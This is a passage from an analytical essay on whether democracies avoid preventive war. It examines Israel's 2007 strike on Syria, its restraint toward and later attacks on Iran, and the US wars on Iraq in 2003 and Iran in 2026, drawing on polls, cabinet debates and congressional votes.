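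Olmert wanted the United States to bomb the reactor. He thought that Syria would be less likely to retaliate against the Americans and that Iran would take the attack as a warning. On 13 July President George W. Bush refused and proposed diplomacy instead. The CIA was sure the building was a reactor, but it had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead, so it had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme. After the failure to find such weapons in Iraq, Bush felt he could not justify an attack on that basis. Eliot Cohen, then an adviser at the State Department, told Makovsky that many officials did not want a third war in the Middle East and thought Americans would have no patience for one.

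This is good evidence for the restraint Schweller attributes to democracies, although it comes from the United States rather than Israel. American officials held back partly because they expected public opposition. But the United States had much less to fear from a Syrian bomb than Israel did, so its motive for attacking was weaker. Bush also did not object to a preventive strike by someone else. He told Olmert that the United States would not get in Israel's way and promised to keep the secret. Bass finds that this consultation strained relations much less than Begin's surprise strike had in 1981.

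Ehud Barak, who became defence minister in June, agreed that Israel must destroy the reactor but wanted to wait. He told the planners to start again because one of their plans might leave the reactor standing and the other would probably cause a war. He also feared a repeat of the 2006 war with Hezbollah and wanted to give the army more time to prepare. Olmert suspected that Barak was waiting for the official inquiry into that war to force him out. At a cabinet meeting on 1 August, a general began to read out the army's advice to attack soon, and Barak ordered him to stop. Olmert took the general's notes and read them aloud.

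The ministers met about half a dozen times before they voted on 5 September. Olmert and Barak had amended the resolution by hand to mention the possibility of war. Only Avi Dichter abstained, because he objected to leaving the final decision to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni. Those three ordered the attack that evening. The day before, an American journalist had asked the Israeli embassy in Washington about a Syrian reactor, and the chief of staff wanted to strike before the story broke. Press scrutiny, which is supposed to make a surprise attack harder, gave the government another reason not to wait.

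Eight aircraft destroyed the reactor that night, killing at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen. Israel then kept silent because its analysts believed that President Bashar al-Assad would avoid a war if he did not have to admit losing a secret reactor. Officials called this his "zone of denial". As the analysts expected, Syria did not retaliate. It announced that its air defences had driven off Israeli planes and that the planes had dropped their munitions in an empty area.

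Israeli voters therefore knew within a day that something had happened, and could learn much of the rest from foreign reports. American intelligence officials briefed Congress in April 2008. But the Israeli government did not acknowledge the 2007 strike until 21 March 2018, nine years after Olmert left office. This silence makes it unlikely that Olmert attacked to win votes. A poll in June 2007 had suggested that his party would fall from 29 seats to 11, yet he did not publicly claim the strike as a success.

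### How Schweller's restraints fared

Schweller expected voters to resist a preventive war because they would have to pay for it and fight in it. Neither strike required this of them. Yadlin explains that in 1981 Iraq had no border with Israel, had no missiles that could reach it and was fighting a war with Iran. Syria in 2007 was much more dangerous because it had a border with Israel, missiles and chemical weapons, but Israel's chief of staff told ministers that a war was unlikely.

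The restraint is much weaker when a strike is unlikely to lead to war. In the two-period example of preventive war, the penalty was 0.3. If voters would punish only a war, and a strike has a one in ten chance of leading to one, the government expects a penalty of 0.03.

Israel avoided the openness of democratic government by planning both strikes in secret. An estimated 80 to 100 people knew beforehand that Israel intended to destroy the Iraqi reactor, but none of them stopped the raid by making it public. Ministers debated both attacks, and in 2007 Barak's objections led the planners to look for a safer method. By then, however, Israel's leaders disagreed only about when and how to destroy the Syrian reactor, and the public could not take part in the debate.

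The moral objection is harder to assess. Israeli planners tried to limit deaths. In 1981 they rejected a commando raid partly because it might have killed many guards and foreign scientists. They also chose a Sunday because they believed the French technicians would be at home, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak*. Bombing a single building was also easier to justify than an invasion.

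In both cases the government also wanted to attack before the reactor was running, to avoid spreading radioactive material. The physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected Osirak in 1982, rejected the claim that bombing it later would have spread fallout over Baghdad, and Barak argued in 2007 that Israel could safely attack soon after the Syrian reactor started. Still, moral concern for civilians gave the government a deadline, and so a reason to attack early. As Yadlin describes the resulting dilemma, an early attack is feasible but hard to justify, and by the time the threat is clear enough to justify an attack, it is too late to bomb.

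Schweller's moral argument was about attacking a country that has not attacked first, so it applies to a strike on one building as much as to an invasion. Neither Makovsky nor Wertman describes any Israeli minister objecting to the 2007 strike on that ground.

### Does a strike count?

The argument for counting a strike as preventive war is that a government cannot be sure, when it decides to attack, that the target will not fight back. In 2007 the Israeli cabinet acknowledged the danger of war in writing, the army prepared for one, and Olmert told his ministers that the risk was worth taking. Under the usual threshold of battle deaths, that decision fails to count as the start of a preventive war only because Assad held back.

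Some definitions of preventive war, including Levy's, have no such threshold. Fuhrmann, who has studied attacks on nuclear programmes statistically, discusses both Israeli raids as part of the danger of preventive war.

The argument against counting a strike as preventive war is that Schweller's theory is mainly about the burdens of war, which voters may refuse to bear even if they accept a raid by a few aircraft. Finkel treats a preventive strike as a separate kind of operation, "well below the threshold of war". Israel tried hard to stay below that threshold in 2007, ordering its pilots not to shoot down Syrian aircraft unless the aircraft interfered with the mission. The 2007 strike therefore does not show that Israel's government was willing to start a war.

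The second argument is right about the absolute claim. That claim concerns wars, so neither raid refutes it, and counting the raids as wars would change its meaning. The 2007 strike still counts against the claim more than the 1981 raid does, because Olmert's cabinet accepted a small chance of a war that it expected to be worse than the one in 2006, whereas Begin faced little risk of war with Iraq. The cabinet's decision is some evidence that a democracy will risk a preventive war, though much weaker evidence than Israel's decision to invade Egypt in 1956.

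Using the distinction between preventive wars and preventive strikes to defend Schweller's explanation as well is an evasion. Moral objections and open government should make any unprovoked attack difficult, whatever its size, but they did not prevent the strikes on Iraq and Syria. Only the fear of heavy costs can explain why a democracy would refuse to start a preventive war but agree to a preventive strike.

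## Israel and Iran, from restraint in 2009–2012 to attack in June 2025

Iran's nuclear programme was a much harder target than the single reactors in Iraq and Syria, and attacking it risked a much larger war. Between 2010 and 2012 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had the army prepare to bomb Iran's nuclear sites but never gave the final order. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked them, again under Netanyahu. Israel was a democracy both times, so its form of government cannot explain why it attacked only the second time. Democracy could still explain the delay if voters, parliament or the cabinet stopped Netanyahu the first time.

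### A closing window

In November 2011 Ehud Barak, still defence minister, said that in less than a year Iran's programme would enter a "zone of immunity", beyond the reach of an Israeli attack. Iran was dispersing its facilities and had built a fortified uranium enrichment plant near the village of Fordow. The United States had bombs and aircraft that could destroy such sites, and would be able to attack long after Israel no longer could. *Restraining an Ally* (Sobelman 2018) explains that the two allies therefore had different timetables. The United States could wait to see whether sanctions and diplomacy worked, but if Israel waited, it would soon depend on the United States to act.

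Barak did not think any American president could promise to attack Iran later. He told President Obama in 2012 that there were "no future contracts in statesmanship", because a leader facing the decision in a year or two would consider only his own country's interests at that time. This is Fearon's commitment problem, but between allies. If the United States could have bound itself to attack later, Israel would have had less reason to attack at once.

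Netanyahu and Barak first ordered the army to prepare for a strike in 2010, at the end of a ministers' meeting about something else. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel leaders ordered preparedness for Iran strike in 2010* (2012) describes an Israeli television report on what happened next. Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, replied that the army was not ready. Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, said that only the security cabinet could authorise a step that might lead to war. The two leaders dropped the order.

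Barak later told his biographers that plans to attack Iran had failed three times. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015), he said the army lacked the capability in 2010. In 2011 a new chief of staff, Benny Gantz, said the army could do it, but two ministers, Moshe Yaalon and Yuval Steinitz, objected to the losses Israel might suffer. In 2012 the planned date clashed with a joint exercise with American forces. The dates are uncertain, since The Jerusalem Post's *Ehud Barak* (2015) places the plan that Yaalon and Steinitz rejected in 2009 or 2010. Barak also had an interest in showing that others had lost their nerve, and Yaalon complained of "distorted versions" of events.

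### Who stopped the strike

Netanyahu needed the approval of the 14-member security cabinet, and he tried to win over a smaller group of senior ministers first. In November 2011 Jewish Journal (2011) quoted an official as saying that opponents of an attack had a "small advantage" in the cabinet. The following year, Ynetnews' *Official: Cabinet hasn't discussed Iran since October* reported that eight senior ministers were evenly divided. Netanyahu, Barak, Steinitz and Avigdor Lieberman favoured an attack, while Yaalon, Dan Meridor, Eli Yishai and Benny Begin, whose father had ordered the raid on Iraq's reactor, opposed it. By the autumn Barak seemed to have changed his mind, which the Middle East Policy Council thought would leave Netanyahu with only two reliable supporters in the group.

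Netanyahu has said that a lack of cabinet support stopped him from attacking Iran. "If I'd had a majority, I would have done it," he told The New York Times in 2019, in an interview summarised in Bachner's *Israel said again mulling raid on Iran*. The remark was useful to him because he was campaigning for re-election against Gantz, who had opposed the strike. But Graham Allison and Shai Feldman had already written in *Why Netanyahu Backed Down*, published in The New York Times in October 2012, that he had failed after months of effort to win a majority even in his inner cabinet.

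This is the clearest case since 1955 of Israeli ministers refusing a prime minister who wanted to attack. A dictator who rules alone could have ignored them. But according to Barak, Yaalon and Steinitz objected because of Israel's likely losses, not because they thought it wrong to attack a country that had not attacked first. An autocrat's advisers might have raised the same objection.

The security chiefs strongly supported the ministers who had doubts. In 1981 the heads of the Mossad and military intelligence had also opposed the raid on Iraq, but only in private, and Begin overruled them. This time the critics went public. Dagan called an early attack on Iran "the stupidest idea I have ever heard" and repeated his case on American television. Yuval Diskin, who had led the domestic security service, said that he and many colleagues distrusted Netanyahu's and Barak's motives. Clive Jones,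 in *Israel's Security Nexus as Strategic Restraint*, describes the critics as a "security nexus", a group of serving and retired officials who disagreed about much else but united to prevent this strike.

Their campaign depended on democracy in one respect, because a retired spy chief in an autocracy could hardly denounce the leader's war plans on television. But Jones also points out that these officials were unelected and accountable to few people. Amos Yadlin, the former head of military intelligence, thought Dagan should have resigned if he felt so strongly while in office. The officials' main arguments were practical. They expected a strike to delay Iran's nuclear program only briefly, damage Israel's alliance with the United States, and provoke retaliation by Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran arms.

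The Obama administration strongly opposed an Israeli attack. Obama was withdrawing troops from Iraq, was still fighting a war in Afghanistan and faced an election in November 2012. His officials feared that Israel would start a war and leave the United States to finish it. When the defense secretary, Leon Panetta, asked for two weeks' warning of an attack, Barak refused to promise even 24 hours. The administration then sent senior officials to Israel every few weeks, partly because Israel was unlikely to attack while one of them was visiting or about to arrive. The American ambassador, Daniel Shapiro, told Sobelman that this gained the administration three weeks at a time.

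The United States also made waiting safer for Israel. It imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank and oil exports sooner than it otherwise would have, and it improved a 30,000-pound bomb designed for buried targets. Panetta showed Barak a film of the bomb destroying a replica of the Fordow plant.

Even so, according to Barak, someone close to Netanyahu suggested in the summer of 2012 that Israel attack two weeks before the American election, when Obama would find it hard to object. Barak called this "a political trap". In *By Avoiding a Strike on Iran before U.S. Election* (2012), Makovsky and Sass recall that Israel had attacked Egypt just before the 1956 American election, and that the following months were the worst in the history of the alliance. Barak later said that drawing the United States into a confrontation it did not want was quite different from striking alone.

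### Was it a bluff?

All this depends on whether Netanyahu really meant to attack. Sobelman shows that Israel created a war scare to make the United States put more pressure on Iran. Some of its preparations seem to have been meant for American intelligence to see. If the threat was only a bluff, the episode is weak evidence about restraint, because nobody had to stop Israel from attacking.

Even senior officials could not tell whether Netanyahu and Barak intended to attack. The two made ministers sign an extra secrecy agreement and told them very little. Tamir Pardo, who succeeded Dagan as head of the Mossad, received an order in 2011 to be ready for an attack within 15 days. He suspected that Netanyahu was signalling to the Americans, but he also thought that a prime minister could not give such an order just as a drill. Barak said the preparations were real, "which doesn't necessarily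 mean that we would have done it".

Netanyahu most likely wanted to attack if he could get enough support, and used the threat to obtain sanctions in the meantime. He spent months looking for a majority in the cabinet, which a pure bluff would not have required.

### What voters thought in 2012

Most Israelis opposed a strike without American support. The size of the majority depended on the question, as four polls from 2012 show.

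| Poll | Respondents | For a strike without the United States | Against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telhami, February | All Israelis | 19% | 76% |
| Truman Institute, March | All Israelis | 42% | 51% |
| Peace Index, August | Jewish Israelis | 27% | 61% |
| PCPSR, September | All Israelis | 18% | 76% |

Telhami (2012), in *Israeli Public Opinion Survey*, told respondents that the United States, Britain and Germany had advised against a strike, then offered three answers. The 76% consists of 42% who would strike only with American support and 34% who would not strike at all. PCPSR's *Joint Israeli Palestinian Poll, September 2012* (2012), from a Palestinian research centre working with the Hebrew University's Truman Institute, also distinguished a joint strike from an Israeli one. Its 76% consists of 52% who favoured only a joint strike and 24% who opposed any strike. The March result, which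 appears in USIP's *9 Polls on U.S. and Israeli Opinions on Iran*, differs from the other two. That survey seems to have had separate questions on strikes with and without American support, so people who preferred a joint attack could still approve of Israel attacking alone.

These polls are poor evidence of a moral objection to preventive attack. In September about 70% of Israelis would have accepted a strike with American help, and only a quarter opposed any strike. Most of them disliked the risk of acting alone. It is also doubtful that they would have punished Netanyahu for attacking alone. +972 Magazine, reporting the August figures in *Poll: Israeli Jews oppose a unilateral strike on Iran*, judged that most opponents would not do much to stop such a strike.

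Democratic institutions therefore explain only part of the restraint of 2010–2012. Ministers withheld the majority Netanyahu needed, and officials could argue against him in a free press. Parliament played little part, and public opinion mostly reinforced doubts that ministers and officials already had. Those doubts, about military success, retaliation and the alliance with the United States, had all weakened by 2025.

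### How Israel's odds improved

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran then abandoned many of the limits. By Barak's reckoning, Iran had long passed the point at which an Israeli attack could succeed. But Iran had also become less able to defend itself and retaliate, which improved Israel's chances in a war.

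In 2012, 68% of the Israelis in Telhami's survey expected Hezbollah to join Iran in retaliating for a strike. By the end of 2024 Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and crippled its forces. Iran had also fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in April and October that year. Berenji (2025), in *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, notes that few got through Israel's defences. Israelis therefore had a much better idea of the damage Iran could do.

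Israel's response to the October attack badly damaged Iran's air defences. According to officials quoted in The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, Netanyahu then issued a general order to prepare a strike. Intelligence officers began listing Iranian scientists and commanders to kill. The air force destroyed air defences in Lebanon, Syria and Iraq to clear a route for its bombers, while other officials worked to win American support.

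The two-period example of preventive war shows why better odds of winning can matter as much as a greater threat. The declining state in the example has a 0.8 chance of winning now, and it attacks because war now is worth 1.5 to it and peace only 1.3. If its chance were 0.6, war would be worth 1.1 and it would wait, even though the future it fears would be the same. Israel's chance of winning was more like 0.6 in 2012 and more like 0.8 by 2025.

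The improvement also counts against the argument for attacking in 2012. Netanyahu and Barak thought that Israel's opportunity was about to disappear, but 13 years later Israel had a better one. Waiting did have a drawback, because Iran had much more enriched uranium by then. But the argument for "better now than later" depends on a forecast, and theirs was at least partly wrong.

American policy changed too. In 2012 the Obama administration sent officials to Israel every few weeks to prevent a strike. In 2025 Trump preferred a negotiated agreement and gave Iran 60 days to reach one, but he did not stop Israel from attacking when the deadline passed.

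### How close Iran was to a bomb

By May 2025, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Iran had just over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90%, and going from 60% to 90% takes little further work. By the agency's measure, Iran had enough for about nine bombs if it enriched the uranium further. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had violated its obligations to inspectors.

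Governments disagreed about whether Iran was using the material to build a weapon. Israeli intelligence reportedly had information that Iran, while negotiating with the United States, was making final preparations to test the assembly of a bomb. But in March Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Trump said in June that she was wrong. Israel did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to settle the question.

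A similar disagreement had existed in 2012. In a report from that October, which Jones cites, Mossad said that Iran did not appear ready to enrich uranium to the level needed for a bomb, although Netanyahu was describing a much more urgent danger. Israel also had a stricter red line than the United States. It wanted to stop Iran from being able to build a bomb quickly, while Obama wanted to stop it from actually building one.

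A preventive motive does not require evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Israel had a reason to attack if it expected Iran to become able to produce one at short notice and feared what would follow. The dispute over whether Iran had made that decision matters much more for the Israeli government's claim that it had no time left.

### The twelve-day war

Israel's security cabinet approved the attack on the evening of 12 June. Israeli media reported a unanimous vote, a marked change from 2012. About 200 aircraft took part in the first wave, together with drones launched from secret bases inside Iran. They hit nuclear sites, missile stores and launchers, radar stations and airfields, and killed nuclear scientists and many of Iran's most senior commanders.

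This was a far wider set of targets than in 1981 and 2007, when Israel bombed a single building each time. Lobell argues that one building was enough in 1981 because Iraq depended on an imported reactor, which helps explain the difference. Iran had its own scientists and scattered, fortified plants, so destroying one building would have achieved little. It also had an arsenal of missiles with which to retaliate.

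Iran answered with ballistic missiles, many of them aimed at Israeli cities. On 22 June the United States attacked three Iranian nuclear sites. Its bombers hit Fordow and Natanz with the type of bomb that Panetta had shown Barak in 2012, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire began on 24 June. When Israel accused Iran of breaking it and prepared to retaliate, Trump intervened. Netanyahu's office said that Israel had struck one radar installation and then "refrained from additional attacks", according to NPR's *Israel was once deterred from striking Iran* (2025). Trump, like Obama, could limit what Israel did, but he did so only after the war had achieved much of what Israel wanted.

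How much the June 2025 attack achieved is uncertain. Berenji reports early intelligence estimates that the bombing had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by several months or, at best, a few years. Nobody outside Iran could account for Iran's 60% enriched uranium, and Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in 2026.

Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel, nearly all of them civilians. The Iranian government put Iran's dead at just over 1,060. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, an Iranian group based in the United States, counted 1,190, made up of 436 civilians, 435 military personnel and 319 people it could not classify.

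The total therefore passed 1,000, but battle deaths as the Correlates of War project defines them probably did not, because the project excludes civilians. Even if all 319 unclassified people were soldiers, military deaths on the Iranian side would come to 754. A defender of the absolute claim could say on that basis that June 2025 was not a war. That would be a strange description of twelve days of bombing between two states, and the claim would then depend on a threshold that researchers designed for other purposes.

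### Support at home

Between 15 and 17 June, pollsters for the Israel Democracy Institute's *"Rising Lion" Survey* (2025) asked Israelis, "Do you support or oppose Israel's decision to launch an attack on Iran?" Jewish and Arab citizens gave sharply different answers.

| Answer | Jews | Arabs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 82.0% | 11.0% | 70.0% |
| Support, but the timing was wrong | 9.6% | 12.4% | 10.1% |
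| Oppose | 2.9% | 65.1% | 13.4% |
| Don't know | 5.5% | 11.5% | 6.5% |

Other surveys found similar results. INSS's *The Israeli Public and the Campaign Against Iran* (2025) found 73% in favour and 18% against on 15–16 June. *Poll Reveals Stark Jewish-Arab Divide Over Israel's War with Iran* (Benson, 2025) describes a university poll in which 83% of Jewish Israelis supported the strikes and 73% of Arab Israelis opposed them.

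Strong opposition to the attack came mainly from a minority whose parties were outside the government. Among Jewish Israelis, majorities on the left, in the centre and on the right supported it, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Flash Survey* (2025).

The same institute asked whether Israel had been right to attack after only informing the Americans, without first making sure they intended to take part. It told respondents to assume that Israel could not destroy Iran's nuclear capabilities without American help. Even so, 69% of Jews said the decision was right and 20% said it was wrong. In 2012 most had opposed going alone. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier polls were about a possible strike and this one was about a war that had already begun. People tend to support their country once it is fighting, and the first days had gone well for Israel.

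The attack also met little opposition from prominent Israelis. Yair Lapid, the leader of the opposition, backed it, as did Gantz, an opposition politician who had opposed an attack when he was chief of staff. In 2012, former heads of the security services had challenged the case for war on television, and most Israelis were against a lone strike. Most Israelis supported the attack in 2025. This contrast fits Katz's argument that the public restrains a leader mainly when well-known figures challenge the case for war.

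Netanyahu did not immediately lose support over the attack. His party, Likud, rose in a poll taken at the height of the fighting, and the share of Israelis who trusted him went from 26% in May to 35%, still far below the 82% who trusted the army. Many Israelis supported the attack despite doubts about what it would achieve and how it would end. Only 9% of respondents to the INSS survey thought it would remove the Iranian nuclear threat completely, and 47% thought the government had no plan for ending the campaign.

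### Preventive, preemptive or already at war

The Israeli army called the operation "preemptive". It said that Iran was closer than ever to obtaining nuclear weapons and that this, together with Iranian threats to destroy Israel, put the country's existence in imminent danger. Israel's ambassador to the United Nations added that Iran had been planning to attack soon on several fronts.

If Israeli leaders expected an Iranian attack within days, the war was preemptive. But Israel published no evidence that one was coming, and Netanyahu had ordered preparations months earlier. Those preparations do not rule out a sudden alarm just before the war, since armies prepare for many wars they never fight. However, the army's statement described a weapon that Iran was about to acquire, rather than an imminent attack. That is a reason for preventive war, as Levy and most other scholars use the term.

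*A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, an analysis by international lawyers on the website Just Security, argues instead that Israel was already at war when it attacked Iran in June 2025. Groups that Iran armed and influenced had been attacking Israel since October 2023. Iran had attacked Israel directly twice in 2024, Israel had struck back each time, and Iranian leaders kept threatening to do more. On this view, the June operation sharply escalated an existing conflict and did not need a separate legal justification.

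Another international lawyer, Marko Milanovic, replied that Israel's own leaders had given a different purpose for the attack, which was to prevent Iran from using nuclear weapons in the future. He also doubted that occasional missiles from Hezbollah or the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, could make it necessary and proportionate to bomb nuclear sites and kill Iran's military leaders.

Lawyers disagree about whether the attack was lawful, but its legality is a separate question from its cause. A state can escalate an existing conflict for preventive reasons. Just Security itself attributes the timing partly to Hezbollah's weakness and to a gap in Iran's air defences that would close once Iran repaired them. A state that attacks because its enemy is temporarily weak and may soon have a nuclear weapon is acting on a preventive motive.

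Berenji therefore calls the operation a preventive war, which is the best of the three descriptions. But Schweller's moral restraint applies only to unprovoked attacks, so the argument that the operation was part of a continuing war still matters. By June 2025 Iran had twice fired missiles at Israel, so most Israelis had no reason to see their government as the aggressor. The war shows that a democracy can fight for preventive reasons with overwhelming support from its majority, but not that the same voters would have supported attacking a country that had not attacked them.

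### Netanyahu's political position

Netanyahu also had personal reasons to want a successful war. He was on trial for corruption, and many Israelis blamed him for failing to prevent the Hamas attack of October 2023. Early on 12 June, about a day before the attack on Iran, his coalition narrowly defeated an opposition bill to dissolve the Knesset, by 61 votes to 53. In the Israel Democracy Institute survey, 68% of Arab respondents thought his reasons for attacking when he did were mainly political. Only 19% of Jewish respondents agreed, although about half of those on the left did.

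Diskin had made a similar accusation in January 2013, when he said that "personal, opportunistic interests" came first for Netanyahu and Barak. Because critics made the charge on both occasions, it is a weaker explanation of why Israel attacked only on the second. Netanyahu had sought a strike on Iran since at least 2010, long before his trial, and he ordered preparations for the June 2025 attack in the autumn of 2024, months before the Knesset vote. The opposition leaders who backed the attack had no interest in saving him.

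Netanyahu's political troubles could still have affected the date or made him more willing to take the risk, and the available evidence does not rule out either. But there were also military reasons to attack in June, since Iran was repairing its air defences and Trump's deadline had just passed. If politics did influence him, it gave an elected leader a reason to attack sooner, as it had with Begin before the 1981 election.

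## The United States in Iraq in 2003 and, with Israel, in Iran in 2026

Schweller explained Israel's attacks by arguing that Israel was an unusual democracy because constant danger had made it more like an authoritarian state. That explanation would look much weaker if a safer democracy had launched similar attacks. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, arguing that it had to stop Saddam Hussein from building up his weapons, and joined Israel in attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Both targets were far weaker than the United States, so neither war tests the claim about great powers.

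### The argument for invading Iraq

In June 2002 President George W. Bush told graduating army officers that if the United States waited for threats "to fully materialize", it would have waited too long. In October he admitted that the government did not know how close Iraq was to a nuclear weapon, but said it had every reason to assume the worst.

The administration spoke of preemption, but in a study of the debate presented a few weeks before the invasion, Silverstone noted that supporters of the war rarely claimed Iraq was about to attack. Senator John Warner, who co-sponsored the resolution authorising force, said that Iraq might be six months or six years from a bomb. The CIA thought an unprovoked Iraqi attack unlikely and judged that Iraq would be most likely to use chemical or biological weapons if the United States attacked first.

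The expected shift in power was modest. An Iraqi bomb would not have made Iraq stronger than the United States, but it would have made any later war in the Gulf harder to fight and might have encouraged Saddam to threaten his neighbours. This still fits Levy's narrow definition of prevention, which covers a declining state's fear of a harder victory later as well as its fear of defeat. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons, but that does not change the classification, because a preventive motive depends on what leaders expect.

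Prevention was one motive for the war, but most supporters also connected Iraq with the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. In the House of Representatives, 71% of the resolution's supporters mentioned those attacks or the danger that Saddam would arm terrorists, and only 24% treated Iraq's weapons alone as reason enough for war. Among members of the public who favoured war, 79% believed that Saddam had played a part in the attacks, which he had not. Because these people thought they were striking back at an enemy, their support is weak evidence that Americans would accept a war they knew to be unprovoked.

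### Who objected in Congress

In October 2002 both houses of Congress authorised force against Iraq, the House by 296 votes to 133. Nearly all senators and most representatives explained their votes on the record. Silverstone counted their reasons from the transcripts.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Voted to authorise force | 69% | 77% |
| Rejected preventive war in principle | 23% of those who spoke | 22% of members |
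| Opponents who gave that reason | 70% | 65% |
| Opponents who said the costs were too high without an imminent threat | 31% | 87% |

The moral objection that Schweller described was therefore real, and in the House it was the opponents' main reason. Some Republicans shared it. Jim Leach of Iowa argued against the war on the basis of international law and the Christian just war tradition. Dick Armey, the House majority leader, said that an unprovoked attack would be inconsistent with "what we have been as a nation".

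But Armey put his principle aside and voted for the resolution. Nine of the 22 senators who spoke against preventive war also voted to authorise this one. Senator Richard Durbin proposed an amendment that would have allowed force only against an imminent threat. It won 30 votes, the strongest resistance in the Senate, but eight of the senators who supported it then voted for the resolution without it.

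The objection was also concentrated among liberals. Silverstone classified members by a liberal campaign group's ratings of their voting records, and found that 89% of the House members who voted against the resolution were liberals. But 29% of House liberals voted for it, and Senate liberals favoured it by 21 votes to 19. If fewer than a quarter of legislators will defend a principle, and many of them give it up when the danger seems great enough, it can make a preventive war more controversial but is unlikely to stop one.

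The length of the debate is a problem for another part of Schweller's argument. Kennan thought that a preventive war needed secrecy, but Americans argued about attacking Iraq for about 18 months before their troops were ready. Bush could risk this because Iraq was too weak to make much use of the warning. If that is the reason, open government hinders an attack mainly when the target is strong enough to hit back, and weak states get little protection from it.

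### What Americans told pollsters

Between November 2001 and January 2003, at least half of Americans always favoured using force to remove Saddam. In January 2003, 68% were in favour, but support fell to 43% if thousands of American soldiers would be killed or wounded, and to 26% if allies did not support the war. If United Nations inspectors found that Iraq was hiding weapons, 76% would support an attack, compared with only 28% if the inspectors found none but could not rule them out.

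Support drops when casualties rise, as Schweller would expect. Early in the Cold War, 76% of Americans rejected the idea of going to war with the Soviet Union while the United States still led in nuclear weapons. But fear of casualties and a wish for allies affect support for any war, whereas the demand for evidence is more specific to preventive war.

That demand did not bind the government. The inspectors had found no hidden weapons by March 2003, and Bush attacked anyway. Most Americans supported the invasion once it began. Voters' stated conditions for a war are a poor guide to what they will accept after their government has started one.

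### No weapons, and a delayed reaction

American forces took Baghdad in three weeks. In October 2004 Charles Duelfer, who led the search for weapons, reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had not restarted its nuclear programme. By then about 1,100 American soldiers had died, and majorities in some polls had called the invasion a mistake.

A month after Duelfer's report, voters re-elected Bush. They had little chance to punish him for going to war, because the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, was one of the nine senators who had spoken against preventive war and then voted to authorise this one. Labor's leaders in Israel had likewise backed the invasion of Lebanon at the start.

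Voters reacted in November 2006 by taking both houses of Congress from the Republicans. By then the American death toll had passed 2,800 and Iraq was sliding into civil war. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, resigned the day after the vote. In 2008 Barack Obama, who had opposed the invasion from the beginning, won the Democratic nomination against Hillary Clinton, who had voted for it. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had argued that the Iraqi threat would erupt "at some point" and sent troops to join the invasion. He won re-election in 2005 with a much smaller majority.

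Voters knew in 2004 that the forecast behind the war had been wrong, but they did not turn on the governing party until 2006. The main change between those years was that the occupation was going much worse. This suggests that voters objected more to losing a preventive war than to having fought one.

### How the 2026 war began

In January 2026 Iran's security forces killed thousands of people while crushing protests. The United States then began its largest military build-up in the region since 2003, and in February it held talks with Iran about the nuclear programme. Netanyahu meanwhile lobbied President Trump for a joint attack aimed at Iran's leaders, and Israeli intelligence was reportedly a major factor in Trump's decision. Trump gave the order on 27 February, and the first strikes the next morning killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

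Congress did not vote before the attack on Iran. Afterwards its members blocked attempts to stop the war under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that limits how long a president can fight without congressional approval. Bush had asked for a vote in 2002, five months before he invaded Iraq. Trump showed that an American president can attack without one, although Kennan had thought the separation of powers would make a surprise attack impossible. The build-up was not secret, but the 2026 attack was a surprise in its timing and because it came while the two governments were still negotiating.

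### Preventing a bomb or overthrowing a regime

The American and Israeli governments gave several reasons for the attack, only some of them preventive. Shortly before the war, Trump told Congress that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could reach the United States. On the day of the attack he said the purpose was to change Iran's regime. He cited its killing of protesters, its support for Hamas and Hezbollah, and its past attacks on Americans. At other times the administration spoke of Iran's oil and gas. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, called the attack "pre-emptive", but neither government showed that Iran was about to attack.

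The evidence that the United States had a preventive motive for attacking Iran in February 2026 is thin. Trump had said that the bombing of June 2025 "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. American intelligence reportedly expected Iran to need until 2035 to build missiles that could reach the United States, and a danger that distant does not explain the attack. International inspectors could no longer check Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which was a real cause for concern, but they had found no evidence that Iran was making a weapon.

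Iran's weakness explains the date better. Iran had lost much of its air defence and many of its commanders in 2024 and 2025, its currency had collapsed in December, and its people had risen against the government. A state that attacks a weakened enemy may fear the enemy's recovery, which is a preventive motive, or it may see a chance to get what it has long wanted. A state with either motive would attack at the same moment, so we cannot infer the motive from the timing.

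The preventive motive is easier to believe in Israel's case, because Iranian missiles could already reach Israel and would be far more dangerous with nuclear warheads. Later, in November, Israel's ambassador to Washington, Michael Leiter, said that removing the regime was the only long-term or even medium-term answer to this threat, because Iran's rulers would never give up the pursuit of nuclear weapons (Christenson 2026, *Trump says he won't strike Iran again before 2027*).

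This is the commitment problem in a severe form. If a rising state will rebuild whatever its enemy destroys, and nobody can trust its promise not to, then bombing its factories only gains time. A declining state that believes this has a reason to overthrow its rival's government. Leiter was speaking nine months into the war and may have been justifying it after the fact. But his reasoning would explain why Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, attacked again eight months later, and soon wanted to attack a third time. It also means that preventive aims can grow, as Israel's did from bombing one building in Iraq in 1981 to killing a head of state.

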